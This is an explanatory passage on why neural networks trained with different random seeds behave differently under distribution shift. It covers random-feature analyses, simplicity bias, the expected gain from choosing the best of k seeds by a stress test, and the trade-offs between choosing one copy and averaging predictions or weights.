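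Here g has the same role as a in the linear illustration. To roughly predict the correlation between two stress tests from a single trained model, one could average g over each test, keep only the low-curvature part, and take the cosine. This requires choosing which directions count as free, which *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) describes as far from trivial. The method also examines only the region around one trained network, while another seed may lead to a solution far away.

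### A shift that triples one model's error

D'Amour and colleagues analysed a model that is closer to a neural network but still solvable. It predicts a number from an input x:

f(x) = θ·σ(Wx).

W is a table of random weights that training never changes, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and training adjusts only θ. Each seed gives a different W. If θ has more entries than there are training examples, many choices of θ fit the data perfectly, and training returns the one with the smallest norm. Theorists use this random-feature model as a stand-in for very wide networks, whose weights can move so little in training that the starting weights largely determine the features.

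The correct answer in the analysis is a plain linear rule, y = β·x. As the numbers of features, examples and input dimensions grow in fixed proportion, almost every W gives the same in-distribution error. Call this mean squared error R, and let h₁ and h₂ be the mistakes that two models make on an input. Then

average of (h₁ − h₂)² = 2R − 2 × average of h₁h₂.

The researchers found that the left side is close to 2R over a wide range of model sizes. The average of h₁h₂ must therefore be close to zero, so two models with equal error make nearly unrelated mistakes.

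A suitable shift can then separate the models. The researchers added the same small vector x₀ to every test input. To a good approximation, each model responds to x₀ like a linear rule with slightly wrong coefficients. Let u be the part of a model's coefficients perpendicular to β. If x₀ is also perpendicular to β, the right answers stay the same, and the model's squared error rises by (x₀·u)².

The researchers pointed x₀ along one model's u. That model's error roughly tripled, while the error of a model with an independent W hardly changed. If the two models' u vectors have about the same length, the second model's increase in error equals the first's multiplied by the squared cosine of the angle between the vectors. The geometry is the same as in the linear illustration, except that the vectors here belong to models instead of tests.

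The result depends on choosing the shift against one model whose weights are fully known. In the 80 dimensions that the researchers simulated, a shift of the same size in a random direction perpendicular to β would raise the error by roughly 2.5% instead of 200%, because (x₀·u)² would average about an eightieth of its maximum. The analysis proves that every model has a shift that harms it and spares most of the other models. It doesn't show that new cameras or new hospitals produce such shifts, and the researchers also leave open what the worst possible shift would be.

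It also doesn't explain the correlations in real seed ensembles. If two shifts were aimed at two different members of a set of 50, each would single out one model, and the other 49 would score about the same. The correlation between the tests would be −1/49, or about −0.02. That is weak, but it comes from one outlier on each test, whereas the scores of McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies vary gradually.

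### When every seed learns the same shortcut

These models assume that different seeds can lead training to different solutions. Sometimes, however, training favours one simple solution so strongly that every seed reaches it, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) placed a handwritten digit above a photograph in each training image. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so they were not too hard to learn.

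The researchers trained four standard image networks on images that combined a photograph with a digit, then shuffled either the photographs or the digits in the test images. Shuffling the photographs left the AUC at 1.00 for every network. Shuffling the digits cut it to between 0.50 and 0.53, about the level of guessing, and repeated measurements varied by no more than 0.03. Because scores barely differed between seeds when the digits were shuffled, there was no better seed to choose.

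Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. Two of its input features predict the label perfectly, but one separates the classes with a single cut and the other needs two. With random starting weights, the probability that training puts nearly all the weight on the first feature approaches 1 as the number of input features grows. In experiments with larger networks on similar data, scaling the starting weights up or down by a factor of ten made no difference.

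Two further experiments show how the features in a dataset determine whether models trained with different seeds behave differently. The first dataset had 50 equally complex and equally predictive features. The second had one simpler but unreliable feature alongside complex features that predicted the label perfectly. The researchers trained networks separately on each dataset and then combined their predictions.

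| Training data | What separate runs learned | Accuracy of one network | Improvement from combining 5 | Improvement from combining 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally complex features | Different features | about 75% | about 15% | about 20% |
| One simpler, unreliable feature | The same unreliable feature | about 75% | none | none |

With equally complex features, stress tests can correlate negatively. Suppose each run relies on exactly one of m features, chosen at random, and each stress test scrambles a different feature. A run that fails one test must pass all the others, and the correlation between any two tests is −1/(m − 1), which is −1 for two features and about −0.02 for 50.

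It is unclear how far simplicity bias extends to natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that demonstrations of the bias used partly artificial data because "feature" has no general definition. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the bias is weaker when the simple feature predicts the label only for some subgroups, in which case networks keep some ability to use the complex features.

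The amount of training data matters too, according to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as a search for the shortest combined description of the model and the data. A complex feature takes more bits to describe but leaves less of the data unexplained, so it is worth using once

number of examples > extra bits for the model / bits saved per example.

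For example, if a complex feature takes 1,000 extra bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, a network should switch to it at about 10,000 examples. In experiments, networks changed features in the order the theory predicts. The theory doesn't cover seeds directly, but seeds probably differ most near the switching point, where the two solutions are about equally good.

### The gain from picking the best of k seeds

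When seeds do differ, a developer can train k copies and keep the one that scores best on test A. How much this helps on test B depends on the correlation r between the tests. If the two scores follow a joint bell curve, a copy that is t standard deviations above average on A will on average be r × t standard deviations above average on B. The best of k copies on A is on average m_k standard deviations above the mean, where m_k is the expected largest of k draws from a standard bell curve. If s_B is the seed spread on B, then

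expected gain on B = r × s_B × m_k.

The table uses a spread of 0.8 percentage points on B, the standard deviation of the ResNet-50 copies' scores on altered contrast. The middle correlation, 0.37, is the one Jordan found between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Copies trained (k) | m_k | Gain if r = 0.1 | Gain if r = 0.37 | Gain if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
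| 50 | 2.25 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Using a better test increases the gain more than training more copies does. Going from 50 copies to 1,000 takes twenty times as much training and raises the gain by less than 50%, while using a test that correlates at 0.37 instead of 0.1 nearly quadruples it.

These gains are averages, so the chosen copy can still be worse than a typical one on B. With 50 copies, this happens about 41% of the time if the correlation is 0.1 and about 19% of the time if it is 0.37. If the correlation is negative, choosing by A makes the expected score on B worse.

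The expected gain depends as much on how widely scores vary across seeds as on the correlation between tests. ResNet-50's scores on pixelated photographs have a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds, so choosing by a test that correlates with them at only 0.1 would gain about 0.5 points on average. Choosing among Jordan's ResNet-18 copies by ImageNet-R would gain only about 0.2 points on ImageNet-Sketch, despite the higher correlation, because those copies differ much less.

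The formula applies to the scores a developer sees, which include noise. Noise in test A reduces the expected gain by lowering r, but noise in test B does not change the expected gain, because it lowers r and increases s_B by the same factor.

### Better tests and fewer free directions

The most direct remedy is to choose seeds using data from the setting where the model will be used. Apart from noise, r is then 1, and the expected gain in the example rises from 0.2 points to 1.8. D'Amour and colleagues recommend designing stress tests around each application's needs, partly because scores on different stress tests correlate weakly.

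Labelled data from a new setting may be scarce, but even a modest amount helps considerably in choosing a copy. In the contrast example, the binomial formula gives noise of at most 1.3 points for a test of 500 images and 0.4 points for one of 5,000. Choosing the best-scoring of 50 copies would then gain at least 0.95 points with the smaller test and 1.6 points with the larger. Here, even 500 images from the new setting would be more useful than an unlimited number from a test whose scores correlate at 0.37 with accuracy in that setting.

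If a model will be used under several shifts, the developer needs several tests. The developer can rescale each test's scores to have the same spread, so that a test with widely varying scores, such as pixelation, doesn't dominate, and then choose the copy with the best average. For q uncorrelated tests, this average has a correlation of 1/√q with each test. With four such tests and a spread of 0.8 points on each, the best of 50 copies gains about 0.9 points on each test. Choosing by only one test would gain 1.8 points on that test and nothing on the other three.

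Averaging several tests can also help with a shift that none of them covers, if the tests correlate only weakly with each other. Suppose each of five tests correlates at 0.1 with the new shift. If they also correlate with each other at 0.1, their average correlates with the new shift at 0.19, which nearly doubles the expected gain from using one test. If they correlate with each other at 0.9, the average is hardly better than a single test. These figures are calculated from the formula, and an experiment on a real seed ensemble could check them.

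An alternative to choosing among seeds is to remove an input that they may rely on to different degrees. D'Amour and colleagues retrained their kidney-injury model without the time of day as an input, and it performed the same on the ordinary test. The retrained model can't respond directly to a change in recorded times, so models trained from different seeds can't differ in that response. Other inputs, such as which lab tests a doctor ordered, may still carry some of the same information.

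Better training data can have a similar effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained models to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men were blond. A pretrained network fine-tuned on the full collection did poorly on its worst group. Fine-tuning the same network on just 64 images, half of them copies with the hair colour edited, gave high overall accuracy and much better results for the worst group. The 64 images showed only women, so the network had to extend what it learned to men. The researchers report averages over 64 runs, which are evidence that the typical model improved but don't show whether the spread across seeds shrank.

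### Averaging predictions or weights

A developer who can't test for the intended use can combine the copies instead of choosing one. In the linear illustration, the average of K copies has a remainder with standard deviation σ/√K, so the spread across seeds shrinks by a factor of √K on every test, however the tests correlate. Averaging therefore makes both unusually bad and unusually good results less likely.

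Averaging the predictions of copies of a neural network that differ only in seed usually raises accuracy, because the mistakes they don't share partly cancel. In the random-feature model, two copies make nearly unrelated mistakes, so averaging them would almost halve the squared error on ordinary data. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments, combining networks helped more when they varied more. Removing either the image augmentation or 80% of the training data lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%, but the networks without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance between runs as those trained on less data. Combining many networks raised accuracy to 91.2% without augmentation and 89.8% with less data.

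D'Amour and colleagues compared averaging several of their 50 ResNet-50 copies with choosing the best single one. Averaging more copies improved accuracy on ordinary images and on the stress tests. The more a test's scores varied across seeds, the more copies the average needed to beat the best single copy. On pixelated photographs, even the average of all 50 did not beat it.

That comparison favours the single copy, because the researchers identified the best one from its score on the same test. The best of 50 copies would typically score about 5.4 points above average on pixelation, but a developer can find it only by testing on pixelated images. Choosing a copy this way can give higher accuracy than combining all 50, and the developer has to run only one network. Combining the copies is safer when the developer has no pixelated images, because a copy chosen by an unrelated test is no better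 on average than a random one.

Averaging the weights would also leave a single network to run. In a linear model, this gives the same result as averaging the predictions. In a deeper network it may fail, because of loss barriers like the one Juneja and colleagues found between the two groups of BERT copies. Weight averaging is therefore more promising for copies from the same low-loss region, and a developer can test the averaged network on ordinary data before using it.
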